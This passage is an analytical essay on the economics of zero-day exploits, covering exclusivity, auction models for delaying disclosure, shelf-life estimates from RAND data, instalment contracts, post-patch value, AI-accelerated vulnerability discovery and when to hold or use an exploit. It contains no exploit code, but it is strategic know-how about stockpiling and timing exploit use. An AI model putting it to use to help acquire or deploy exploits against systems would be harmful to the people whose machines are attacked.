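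An exclusive sale may not cover every part of an exploit. In March 2014, Netragard offered exclusive rights to a Flash exploit for $215,000. The exploit included a component for escaping the browser's sandbox, which, according to the listing, had already sold separately for $120,000 on a non-exclusive basis. The buyer would apparently have been the only customer for the full exploit, but not for the sandbox escape. If another customer's attack exposed the escape, the full exploit would stop working too.

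Any score based on brokers' lists depends heavily on which of these ratios is used. Crowdfense lists an iPhone exploit at 5 to 7 million dollars. A non-exclusive copy would be worth 4 to 5.6 million at the Firefox discount, but only 1.7 to 2.3 million at Toropov's ratio. Neither ratio comes from iPhone exploits. Adriel Desautels of Netragard told Hacking Team that he had also sold iPhone exploits non-exclusively and that the price would be "more palatable" than the exclusive price, but he gave no figure.

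Hacking contests come closer to showing what happens when a buyer can check whether a flaw is new. At its Pwn2Own contest, the Zero Day Initiative compares each successful attack with flaws already on record. Its *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that a team received 8,000 dollars for breaking into LiteLLM, a tool for working with language models, despite using only known bugs.

Cash prizes at Pwn2Own are a poor guide to the value of novelty. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) describes two successful attacks on Red Hat's version of Linux. One combined a known bug with a new one and earned $7,000, while the other used only new bugs and earned $5,000. The likely reason is a rule in Zero Day Initiative's *pwn2own ireland 2026 new targets and categories* that only the first demonstration in a category wins the full cash award. Contest points don't depend on the order,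 and the attack with the known bug earned 1.5 points against the other's 2, a 25% penalty if both were competing for the same number of points.

### Selling delay

In *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, Guo, Hata and Babar (2020) worked out how a seller could earn the most from a single exploit. They divide buyers into offenders, who want to use the exploit, and defenders, who want the flaw fixed. Offenders include police and intelligence agencies, while the only defender is usually the software's maker. After a sale to one offender, the exploit still works for the others, but the model assumes that a defender would fix the flaw immediately, making the exploit worthless to all of them.

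Time in the model runs from 0, when the exploit is ready for sale, to 1, when it would stop being useful anyway. The seller chooses a moment T at which to tell the defender. If v(t) is what a buyer gains at each moment, then

- an offender's total value is the integral of v(t) from 0 to T, the period when the exploit works
- a defender's total value is the integral of v(t) from T to 1, the period when its users are safe

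Offenders therefore want T to be late and defenders want it to be early.

The seller's best plan is to give every offender the full details before anyone pays. The defender learns only what the exploit can do, such as take control of a certain system, because the full details would let it fix the flaw without paying. Everyone then bids. Offenders still have a reason to pay, because the seller will give the defender the details sooner if they bid too little.

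This result requires that buyers do best by bidding honestly, that honest buyers never lose by taking part, and that offenders see the full details before they bid. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (2020), the same researchers explain that offenders typically have many exploits already and need the details to tell whether this one is new to them. Under these conditions, an offender's bid can't affect when it gets the details, so the seller can release them to offenders at the very start without changing how anyone should bid or what they pay.

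Their worked example is a Chrome exploit worth 80,000 to 200,000 dollars to one offender and 500 to 15,000 dollars to Google. The offender's interest fades steadily to nothing by the end of the period, while Google's stays constant. Let a be twice the offender's total value and d be Google's total value, both in thousands of dollars. The seller knows only the ranges in advance and treats every value within them as equally likely. To earn the most on average, it chooses the T that maximises

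(2a − 400)(T − T²/2) + (2d − 15)(1 − T)

The terms 2a − 400 and 2d − 15 are the buyers' "virtual values", which are lower than their true values because the seller has to leave buyers some gain so that they report their values truthfully. If the exploit is worth 150,000 dollars to the offender (a = 300) and 10,000 to Google (d = 10), the best T is 0.975. The offender pays about 102,400 dollars to keep the flaw secret for nearly the whole period, and Google pays 219 dollars for the remainder.

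The seller must be prepared to carry out the threat, which can be expensive. If the exploit were worth 90,000 dollars to the offender, the formula would give T = 0, and the seller would tell Google immediately, losing a sale that might have brought in tens of thousands of dollars. The seller would accept that loss because a reputation for taking low bids would encourage richer offenders to bid low too.

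This plan earns an average of 79,200 dollars across all the possible values. Guo and colleagues compare it with a standard auction rule, known as VCG, in which each buyer pays for the loss its presence causes the others. VCG earns 7,667 dollars for the same exploit and buyers, about a tenth as much. Under VCG, a lone offender pays roughly what Google loses by not getting the fix, however much the exploit is worth to the offender.

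Adding a second offender to the VCG case cuts the price to almost nothing. With Google's value at 10,000 dollars, a single offender who values the exploit at 100,000 would pay 9,500. If a second offender with the same value joined, each would pay only about 60 dollars, because either bid alone would keep the exploit alive for nearly as long as both together. Both would still have full use of it. The low price in this case reflects the selling rule and the number of holders, so reading it as a lack of power would be a serious mistake.

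The model assumes that offenders don't harm each other, which is its least realistic assumption about exclusivity. How much an offender values a flaw depends on when the maker learns of it, but not on how many other offenders have it. Exclusivity among offenders is therefore worth nothing in the model, which is why the seller can supply them all. Toropov's customers evidently faced a different market. Vendors also told DeSombre Bernsen that some US government customers refuse to let them share an exploit even with other agencies. If each extra holder made detection more likely, offenders would be willing to pay less when the seller gave everyone the details at the start, and the proof would no longer work.

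The seller must also make a believable threat and then keep quiet after payment, so the buyer again has to trust a promise. In 2007 Miller described a similar threat, which he called "mutually assured destruction", in which a researcher whose buyer takes the exploit without paying can publish the flaw and make it worthless. He saw it as a deterrent, since carrying it out would earn the researcher nothing. Hacking Team's chief technology officer believed that the French seller Vupen went further and deliberately exposed old vulnerabilities after a set period to stimulate demand for new ones. That is only a customer's accusation, but it shows that buyers worried about what a seller could still do with knowledge it had sold.

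### Whether a buyer can own a secret

For her 2025 Atlantic Council report, DeSombre Bernsen consulted about thirty people, including leaders of exploit companies and current and former officials from the US and allied governments. She concluded that governments "can almost never be sure they truly have a 'unique capability'".

Part of the problem is the number of intermediaries. The Atlantic Council's 2026 study of them found that an exploit may pass through one broker or several between the finder and the final customer. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. The customer often doesn't know who found the exploit, and the finder doesn't know how many governments bought it. Some buyers also require independent testing, occasionally by a company that competes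 with the seller.

When an exploit is stolen, other people hold it without the buyer or seller knowing. North Korean hackers have targeted vulnerability researchers since 2022 to steal their exploits, and insiders can sell copies, as Peter Williams did.

Even when everyone in the chain is honest, somebody else may find the same flaw. Interviewees said that these collisions are becoming more common because a few large companies make most of the products that researchers study. If a buyer discovers that another party has its exploit, the seller can say it was a collision, and the buyer cannot tell whether that is true or the seller broke a promise of exclusivity.

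Outside investigators have the same difficulty. Chinese hackers used a vulnerability linked to NSA tools before those tools leaked in 2017. They may have found it themselves, or caught the NSA using it and copied the attack. In the Exchange case, somebody else may have found the flaw a few days before the researcher who reported it, or may have obtained his findings.

Customers' preference for full exploit chains makes it even harder to be certain that no one else has the same knowledge. If each of three flaws in a chain independently has an 80% chance of being unknown to anyone else, there is only a 51% chance that all three are. Even if the buyer is the only one with the complete chain, its value may depend on other people not disclosing the flaws they know about.

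DeSombre Bernsen's conclusion is about whether buyers can be certain that an exploit is exclusive, and it doesn't establish how often exploits have several holders. Her sources were mostly anonymous, and she acknowledges that many were colleagues from the industry and one was her husband. Companies that sell directly to governments also have an interest in complaining about middlemen. Still, the conclusion doesn't rest heavily on her sources' judgement. It would be surprising if buyers could be sure, since they can't inspect what every other researcher, broker and government knows.

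### Two holders of one flaw

At Pwn2Own Berlin, two teams separately broke into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), both attacks used flaws that somebody had already reported. Without an organiser to check, each team could have kept believing its discovery was new.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have found the same flaw, and each believes nobody else knows about it. At Toropov's ratio, an exploit for it might sell for $120,000 with exclusivity or $40,000 without. What should a ledger of power record for each agent?

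If the ledger records what each could sell the exploit for, 120,000 dollars is a reasonable entry for both. A could sell to one government and B to another, each promising exclusivity in good faith. Together they would collect 240,000 dollars, although the buyers would have overpaid.

The same total is a misleading record of what A and B can do. The flaw gives both access to the same machines, so together they can reach no more than either could alone. Each can also destroy the other's access by reporting the flaw to the maker, though neither knows it. An accountant who could see both holdings should count the access once and give each agent a lower figure for its share of an insecure secret. That figure is probably between 40,000 and 120,000 dollars, since Toropov's non-exclusive price may have allowed for more than two holders.

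No such accountant exists in the real market, so an agent has to allow in its ledger for holders it can't see. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody else has the flaw, it could record 0.8 × 120,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = 104,000 dollars. The estimate of that chance would have to come from measured collision rates. If the estimate were good, the entries would be about right on average over many flaws, though still too high for A and B.

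If A then learned about B, the entry would fall from $104,000 to perhaps $40,000. A could still get into every machine it could reach the day before, and it would now know it had a reason to act quickly.

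## Shelf life: how the price depends on expected survival

Agent A has a reason to act quickly because its exploit will stop working one day, and B's discovery has probably brought that day closer. Shelf life is the time from a vulnerability's discovery or purchase until somebody fixes it or it otherwise stops being useful. A buyer who expects years of access should pay more than one who expects weeks for the same exploit against the same phone.

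### What ends an exploit's life

The maker may find the flaw and patch it. A second researcher may find it and report it, as happened with Ana's picture flaw. A target may notice an attack and work out how the intruder got in. Or the maker may rewrite that part of the program and break the exploit without learning about the flaw.

The best record of these endings dates from well before AI models could find flaws in large numbers. It comes from Ablon and Bogart's RAND study of exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the group's 207 vulnerabilities public. The group had disclosed eight more itself, in some cases because it saw that someone else was about to find them. Code changes had removed another 21 from the current version of the product, but the exploits still worked on older versions. Another 66 were still secret,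 13 would never be patched because nobody maintained the products any more, and 24 had an unclear status.

Researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart had a different impression. They thought most of their exploits died because the code changed, and fewer because somebody else found the flaw. None believed that a customer's attack had exposed one. But sellers rarely learn whether or how a customer uses an exploit, and the RAND data don't record how outsiders found each flaw. Some of the 75 may have become public because somebody noticed an attack.

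### RAND's seven-year average

Ablon and Bogart could estimate survival for 127 of the exploits. Half of these vulnerabilities became public within 5.07 years of the group finding them. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted longer than 9.53. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so estimating the mean life required an assumption about how much longer they would last. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an exploit's risk of exposure is the same every year, whatever its age. A mean life of 6.9 years then corresponds to a hazard of 1/6.9, or about 14.5% a year. On this assumption, a five-year-old exploit that is still secret has as long left, on average, as a new one.

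The assumption of a constant hazard fits the records fairly well. With a mean life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits should have died within 2.0 years, but it took only 1.5. Young exploits probably face somewhat more risk than older ones. If so, an exploit that has survived a few years is a safer purchase than a new one.

Ablon and Bogart found no trait that a buyer could use to reliably predict how long an exploit will last. Exploits that work remotely had an estimated mean life of 5.1 years, against 7.6 for those that need existing access to the machine, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Results for open and closed source software were almost identical. One former manager of exploit developers thought the best sign of a long life was a flaw of a kind that other researchers had already searched for thoroughly, because if they had all missed it, the next person might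 too.

The average may not apply to purchased exploits. The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. By the end of the study, two of them had stopped working because the code was rewritten, and the other seven had become public. Those seven lasted an average of 521 days, or about 1.4 years. The survival analysis excluded them because nobody had recorded when the original finders discovered the flaws. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but a government that buys from a broker is in much the same position as the group was when it bought these exploits.

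Ablon and Bogart also found that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of a given stockpile. At that rate the average exploit would last about 17 years, compared with the mean of 6.9. The figures differ because the 5.8% is the median of yearly results that varied widely, and it is a share of a larger stock, including exploits that the survival analysis left out because their status was unclear or the code had changed. The 14.5% hazard is better for pricing, since the researchers estimated it from how long individual exploits lasted.

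### Why another study found more collisions

In the same year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a much higher figure, based on makers' records of reported flaws. Of 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities in open source software, 12.7% had reports from at least two independent parties. The share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, with Firefox at 14%. The paper's first version had put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system and repeat reports from the same person.

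The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with Ablon and Bogart's figure of 0.87% for 90 days.

Most of the disagreement comes from which flaws each study started with. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that had already been reported, so their data included only flaws that people who report them are able to find. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a private group had found and kept for use in attacks, and asked how many of them the public later discovered. Such a group may search in different places or use different methods than people who report flaws. Flaws found by automated testing, for example, often differ from those a person finds by reading code.

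Timing also matters because discoveries tend to cluster. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed in a cryptographic library for three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes one flaw, others rush to search the same code. A count that starts with the first report therefore starts when other people may already be looking nearby.

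Both studies miss some collisions. Herr and colleagues could count only second reports that arrived before the fix became public, and some software makers never recorded them. OpenSSL's own records, for example, list only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed. Ablon and Bogart counted only outsiders who made a flaw public, so they would miss a foreign intelligence service that found one and kept quiet. Agent A cannot learn from either study how likely it is that somebody else is secretly holding the same flaw. As a small clue, Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already been using one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leaked NSA tools, and that the software's maker had patched it. They warn against reading much into this 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the rest of its stock.

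RAND's data are closer to what a buyer needs to value an unsold exploit, since they follow exploits that somebody was keeping. The higher figures matter more to software makers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. It argues that the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the maker's own staff could fix it. A flaw that several people are about to find is therefore worth little to a spy but a great deal to the maker, so a higher chance of rediscovery should lower broker prices and raise bounties.

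### What a longer life is worth

Suppose that access is worth v a year to the holder, that the hazard is h, and that the holder discounts future benefits at a rate r. The chance that the exploit still works after t years is e^(−ht), and discounting shrinks the benefit at that time by a further e^(−rt). Adding up the benefits over all future years gives the exploit's value:

V = v / (r + h)

The table uses a discount rate of 5%. A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. A hazard of 2 means that if the holder replaced each exploit when it failed, there would be two failures a year on average.

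| Mean shelf life | Hazard h | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND's estimate) | 0.145 | 5.1v |
| 1.4 years (RAND's purchased exploits) | 0.71 | 1.3v |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.49v |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.08v |

If a vulnerability's mean life falls from 6.9 years to six months, its value falls by a factor of ten. A power score based on that value would fall by the same factor, even though the holder can still get into the same phones.

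An exploit's price is a poor guide to the yearly value of access without an estimate of how long the exploit will survive. A chain that sells for 5 million dollars gives access worth about 1 million a year if the buyer expects it to last 6.9 years, and about 10 million a year if the buyer expects it to last six months. If brokers' prices stayed level while exploits stopped working sooner, buyers would be paying more for each year of access.

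The tenfold fall applies to buyers who want continuous access, such as an intelligence service that watches many people for years. Other buyers need an exploit to work only once, as the FBI did when it wanted to open one phone. If such a buyer plans to use the exploit a month from now, the chance that it still works is 98.8% with a mean life of 6.9 years and 84.6% with a mean life of six months, so the buyer should pay only about 14% less for the short-lived exploit.

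The hazard also depends on how carefully the holder uses the exploit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Max Smeets describes FOXACID, an NSA system that matches exploits to targets. It saves the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and uses cheap ones against technically skilled targets, who are more likely to detect an attack. An agency with such a system can expect the same exploit to last longer than a careless agency can. Smeets adds that a buyer who suspects others hold the exploit has less reason to be careful, because their attacks may expose the flaw anyway.

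Survival also affects what a second exploit for the same target adds. Suppose that an agent holds two, each with a mean life of 6.9 years and independent risks. It keeps its access as long as either one works, and the pair is worth

2v / (r + h) − v / (r + 2h) = 7.3v

The second exploit is mostly a backup and contributes 2.2v, compared with 5.1v for the first. Adding up their separate values would instead give 10.3v. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that an organisation needs only a few spares for each product, given how long exploits last. Totalling the prices in a stockpile will therefore overstate what a well-stocked agency can do.

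### Paying by instalments

Nobody knows at the time of sale how long an exploit will last, so buyers hold back part of the price. Hacking Team paid for its first two purchases from Toropov in monthly instalments of roughly 50%, 25% and 25%, which would stop if the vulnerability was patched. The draft deal with Vulnerabilities Brokerage International was stricter, with half paid at once and the rest in four monthly payments of 12.5%.

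If s is the chance of surviving one month, the share of the price that Toropov could expect to collect is

0.50 + 0.25s + 0.25s²

With a constant hazard, s = e^(−h/12), which gives these results for the two contracts:

| Mean shelf life | Toropov, 50/25/25 | Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, 50% plus four payments |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| 6 months | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| 1 month | 62.6% | 57.1% |

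Between the first row and the second, the exploit loses 90% of its value to a buyer who wants steady access, but the expected payment to Toropov falls by only 10%. Instalments of this kind protect a buyer against an exploit that soon stops working, including one that the seller has secretly sold to someone careless. They barely adjust the payment for whether an exploit lasts six months or seven years. The agreed price has to account for that difference, and the two sides set it before either can know how long the exploit will last.

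Netragard used similar terms. Tsyrklevich found that its contract required payment in one sum after a month for exploits priced at up to 40,000 dollars, and in installments of 50, 25 and 25 percent for more expensive ones. If a patch was released before the last payment, the buyer owed only a proportionate share.

Buyers seemed to expect exploits to last less than seven years. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months, although the team thought this benchmark was based more on emotion than on operational data. An exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years has an 87% chance of lasting 12 months, while one with a mean life of six months has a 14% chance. The same team preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months so that it could sell new ones, as long as the cause was a change in the code and not another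 researcher.

### Four Flash exploits

The four Flash exploits that Toropov supplied to Hacking Team show how different the results could be for similar prices.

| Acquired | Agreed price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | $45,000 | Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015, after about 17 months |
| January 2014 | $40,000 | Secret until Hacking Team's archive leaked in July 2015, after about 18 months |
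| April 2015 | $39,000 | Patched within a month |
| May 2015 | Free replacement for the third | Secret until the leak, after about two months |

The first two exploits cost Hacking Team between 2,200 and 2,700 dollars for each month that they lasted. It agreed to pay 39,000 dollars for the third and fourth, which together lasted less than three months, so they cost at least 13,000 dollars a month. The prices gave no indication of how long each exploit would last, since the one that stopped working within weeks cost almost as much as the one that lasted a year and a half.

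Only two of the four exploits stopped working because Adobe learned of the flaw in the ordinary way and patched it. The four lasted about 38 months in total, which is one such patch for every 19 months of use. That is close to the 1.4 years that RAND's purchased exploits lasted, and far below seven years. Four exploits for one frequently attacked program are weak evidence, but Hacking Team's other major purchase, an $80,500 PDF reader exploit, was also short-lived. Adobe patched that flaw in May 2015, about 11 months after Hacking Team began negotiating for the exploit.

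The first two Flash flaws were so similar that Hacking Team worried a single patch would fix both. Toropov told the company that Adobe's security response was poor and that, in his experience, it never found similar bugs. He was right in this case, as Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 and missed the second. Hacking Team's concern was still reasonable, because if one patch can end both exploits, the second is worth less as a spare than the calculation with independent risks implies.

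For the third sale, Toropov proposed that Hacking Team pay everything at once and that he supply a new exploit if a patch came within two months. The company was wary of giving up the instalments, but it received a replacement anyway. Such a warranty carries little risk for a seller with several similar exploits in stock (Toropov's catalogue had three vulnerabilities at the time), but it would be risky for a researcher with only one to sell. It suits a buyer who cares about uninterrupted access more than a refund.

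Some flaws lost their value before the buyer could use them. Rosario Valotta, an Italian researcher on a monthly retainer, found a crash in Internet Explorer that looked exploitable, but Microsoft patched it within a week. In October 2013 he found a promising bug in Firefox. Hacking Team tried for months to turn it into a working exploit and failed, and Vupen then used the same bug to win at the Pwn2Own contest in 2014. Development time uses up part of a flaw's shelf life, so a slow team gets less from a discovery than a fast one.

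### Paying to keep an exploit working

When an update breaks an exploit without removing the flaw, someone who understands the code can often repair the exploit. Ablon and Bogart list this work among the costs that push up prices, along with adapting an exploit to several versions of a product. Some buyers do the repairs themselves. Eugene Ching, a Singaporean researcher who worked for Hacking Team, had a second job with his country's army, testing and fixing the zero-day exploits it bought.

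The survival formula gives an upper limit on what maintenance is worth. Suppose that updates break the exploit at a rate b and that a yearly fee m pays for somebody to repair it each time. Without maintenance the exploit is worth v/(r + h + b), and with maintenance it is worth (v − m)/(r + h). The two are equal when

m = v × b / (r + h + b)

If updates break the exploit once a year on average (b = 1) and the other risks match RAND's estimate, a buyer should be willing to pay up to 84% of the yearly value of access to keep the exploit working. No developer could charge that much if others could do the repair.

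Exploit files are worth more to an agent that has or can hire skilled staff, who can repair the exploits when software updates break them. If a thief copies an exploit chain from a government's servers, both have the same access on the day of the theft. A year later, the government may have repaired its copy several times, while the thief's copy may have stopped working at the first update.

Hacking Team partly shifted from buying finished exploits to paying people to develop them. It gave Ching a one-year consulting contract worth 80,000 Singapore dollars, then about 60,000 US dollars, and a bonus of about 20,000 US dollars when he delivered a Windows exploit. The company also believed that its competitor Gamma had an agreement with Vupen for a constantly restocked supply of zero-days. Such an agreement gives the customer continuous access, so when an exploit stops working, replacing it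 is mainly the supplier's problem. Dividing the cost of the agreement by the number of exploits supplied would therefore not give the price of an exploit in the ordinary sense.

### What an exploit is worth after the patch

N-days remain useful on machines that nobody has patched. Smeets notes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known flaws.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* tracks the prices of n-day exploits, which target publicly catalogued flaws, in a Russian criminal market from 2010 to 2017. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to gain access. The exploits cost between 150 and 8,000 dollars. The most expensive cost a fifth of what Hacking Team paid for a non-exclusive Flash zero-day, although customers, software and quality also differed.

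The average flaw in Allodi's data became public in December 2012, and the average exploit appeared on the criminal market in June 2014, which suggests a typical delay of about a year and a half. New exploits arrived more slowly than researchers had assumed, though the delay shortened over the period. Security software had detected 84% of these exploits in large-scale attacks, so buyers evidently found enough unpatched machines to make exploits for older flaws worth buying.

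The seller of an n-day exploit charges for the work of turning a publicly known flaw into reliable code. The price is therefore closer to replacement cost, the cost of building an equivalent exploit, than to the value of a secret, as it would be for a zero-day. The market's administrators understood this when they blocked a seller who wanted 3,000 dollars for a Windows exploit. Rough attack code for the flaw was already public, and they expected a working exploit to be public soon.

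The value that remains after a patch matters most for exploits with short secret lives. If the holder's access fades as people update, lasting a mean of three months after the patch, the exploit is still worth about 0.25v at the moment of the patch. Including this value adds less than 4% to the value of an exploit with a mean secret life of 6.9 years, but nearly 50% to one with a mean secret life of six months. If secret lives become much shorter, a larger part of what buyers pay for will be access after the maker has fixed the flaw.

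### Discovery by AI: what the 2026 figures measure

The exploits in RAND's data expired when people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concludes that AI is now measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they find. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

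Google's researchers attribute the rise in attacks to the fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools compare a patched program with the old version and build an exploit from the difference than to search for unknown flaws. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, which an AI research agent found without human direction. One group used the flaw in attacks within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days.

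This evidence applies most directly to n-days. If AI tools can turn a patch into an exploit within days, finished n-day code should become cheaper, because the work that Allodi's sellers charged for will take less effort. But many more attackers will then be able to use the flaw in the first weeks, when most machines are still vulnerable. The price would therefore fall while leverage (the change in outcomes that a holder could bring about) rose.

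The effect on secret exploits is harder to infer from these figures, because many of the new disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Totolink, which makes routers, and Oracle. A surge of reports about cheap routers gives little indication of how long an iPhone chain will last. If the doubling in disclosures meant that every secret flaw was twice as likely to become public, the hazard would rise from 14.5% to 29% a year and the value of an exploit would fall from 5.1v to 2.9v, a loss of 43%. Measuring the actual effect would take a private stock of exploits like RAND's, but from the past two years, with the dates when each was discovered and became public.

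Expensive kinds of exploit also appear to be at risk. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, the ability brokers pay most for. In a case from May 2026, a criminal group used an AI model to find a zero-day and planned to exploit it on a large scale. According to The Next Web, Google discovered the flaw and reported it to the maker before the campaign began, so the group lost the exploit. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often attackers lose exploits this way.

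### The half-day

D'Antoine proposes calling a zero-day exploit a "half-day" if it attacks software that AI models search heavily for flaws. The software's maker still doesn't know about the exploit, but she argues that buyers must assume it will have a shorter life, and that it is already "halfway to n" before a researcher finds it.

She reasons that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where the most popular software is the natural material for training models because the researchers know it well and so much depends on it. Anyone with a good enough model may now be able to find a flaw that one of these researchers would once have shared with only a few people. A flaw may also be at risk if the supplier found it with someone else's AI tool, because the tool's owner may be able to find it too, or may already have a record of it.

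She expects buyers to face these risks much earlier in an exploit's life. They may pay for an exploit that duplicates what they already hold, or that a rival also has. Some may stop buying because they decide they can produce all the exploits they need with a model. She thinks the market for half-days could swing quickly between oversupply and shortage, depending on the software, the type of exploit and which openly available models are currently best.

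D'Antoine is arguing from inside the business, since her company, Margin Research, works in it. She points to the steep rise in reported flaws across major operating systems and popular applications, but she offers no measurements of how long exploits in heavily searched software now survive. Her claim is still plausible. The former manager who told Ablon and Bogart that well-searched kinds of flaw last longest was describing a time when searchers' abilities changed slowly. Surviving every past search is good evidence that a flaw is hard for people to find, but weaker evidence that it will be hard for a model not yet released.

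Disagreement about how long an exploit will last could prevent a sale even if the buyer and seller agreed on what it can do. A seller who expects a chain to last 6.9 years would value it at 5.1v, while a buyer who considers it a half-day that will last six months would offer 0.49v. Both could accept a rent of v a year for as long as the exploit works, because they would not have to agree on how long that will be. But the seller's income would then depend on how carefully the buyer used the exploit, which the seller could not check.

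## Why a kept exploit can be worth more than its price

A seller who can't agree with any buyer about how long an exploit will last can keep it. Intelligence agencies keep many. Smeets, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that leaked documents listed fourteen exploits the CIA used against iPhones, and that the agency had bought four of them. The other ten have no purchase price. One way to include them in a measure of informational power is to treat the price of a similar exploit as a minimum, on the grounds that a holder who valued an exploit at less than its price would sell it.

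### The argument for a floor

The argument has four steps:

1. A sale shows that the buyer valued the exploit at the price or more, and that the seller valued it at the price or less.
2. A holder who could sell an exploit and doesn't values keeping it at least as much as the price, less the cost and risk of selling.
3. Keeping the exploit preserves the option to wait for a moment of high stakes and to combine it with other exploits.
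4. The price is therefore a floor for the holder's use value, which is what the holder expects to gain by using the exploit instead of selling it.

If p is the price the holder could get, c is the cost and risk of selling, and K is the use value, then a decision to keep the exploit implies

K ≥ p − c

Suppose a holder turns down 5 million dollars for an exploit, and the effort of finding a buyer and the risk of not being paid would have reduced the value of the sale by half a million. Keeping the exploit must then be worth at least 4.5 million to that holder. It could be worth 500 million, because a refusal sets no upper limit.

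If the argument is right, recorded prices are a biased sample. Most of the documented sellers, such as Miller and Toropov, had no spying operation of their own, so their exploits were worth little to them unsold. An exploit worth a great deal to its finder never reaches the market, so outsiders don't learn what it might have sold for.

### What waiting is worth

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when a holder should use a "cyber resource", their term for whatever gives access to a particular target. It may be one exploit, several, or exploits plus something non-technical, such as an insider. They compare this decision to running a double agent, where saving the agent for an important deception is worthwhile unless the enemy discovers the agent first.

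The model works in years and has five quantities:

- The stakes are what the holder would gain by using the resource this year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future years, but not when high stakes will come.
- The threshold T is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use the resource.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
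- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone.
- The discount factor w is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.

Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average stakes in the years when they do. The value of the resource, V, is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

In a year of use, the holder gains G on average and has a chance S of still having a working resource afterwards. In a year of waiting, the holder gains nothing, but the chance of still having it is P. Solving for V gives

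V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.5. A holder who waits for a 3 or higher uses the resource in two thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time, so V = 3 / (0.19 + 0.24) = 6.98. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.36 |
| 2 | 83% | 6.80 |
| 3 | 67% | 6.98 |
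| 4 | 50% | 6.76 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.91 |
| 6 | 17% | 4.00 |

Using the resource lowers its expected future value by w(P − S)V, which is about 2.5 here, so it is worth using on a roll of 3 but not on a roll of 2.

The best policy is worth about twice the 3.5 that a single use at average stakes would bring, but most of the difference comes from using the exploit more than once. Using it every year regardless of the stakes would still bring 6.36, so waiting for higher stakes adds only about 10%. Waiting adds more if every use reveals the exploit (S = 0). The holder should then wait for stakes of at least 4, and the exploit is worth 4.2, or 20% more than if it were used at once.

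Waiting adds the most value when the stakes are usually low but occasionally enormous, as Axelrod and Iliev think they are in international affairs. If the faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder of the original resource should wait until the stakes are at least 16. The resource is then worth 25.8, compared with 19.1 if it is used every year. A criminal who steals credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every year and has no reason to wait.

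The example's persistence of 0.9 is close to the figure of about 0.87 implied by the mean life of 6.9 years in RAND's data. The example's stealth may be too high. Axelrod and Iliev cite research that found zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, which would mean a stealth of about 0.31 if the risk of discovery were constant. With a persistence of 0.87 and a stealth of 0.31, the best threshold is still 3, but the value falls to 5.4. The 312-day average covers only attacks that were eventually detected, so a careful agency could probably stay undetected for longer.

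If each point on the die is worth $1 million, the holder in the original example should refuse an offer of $5 million. The exploit is worth about $5.7 million in a year when the holder rolls a 1 or 2 and waits, and $9.1 million in a year when the holder rolls a 6, but a broker's price list would be the same in both years.

### Selling a copy and keeping one

Selling an exploit means giving up less than selling a house does, because the seller can keep a copy. After a non-exclusive sale, the seller still has access, but it will probably end sooner than it would have without the sale.

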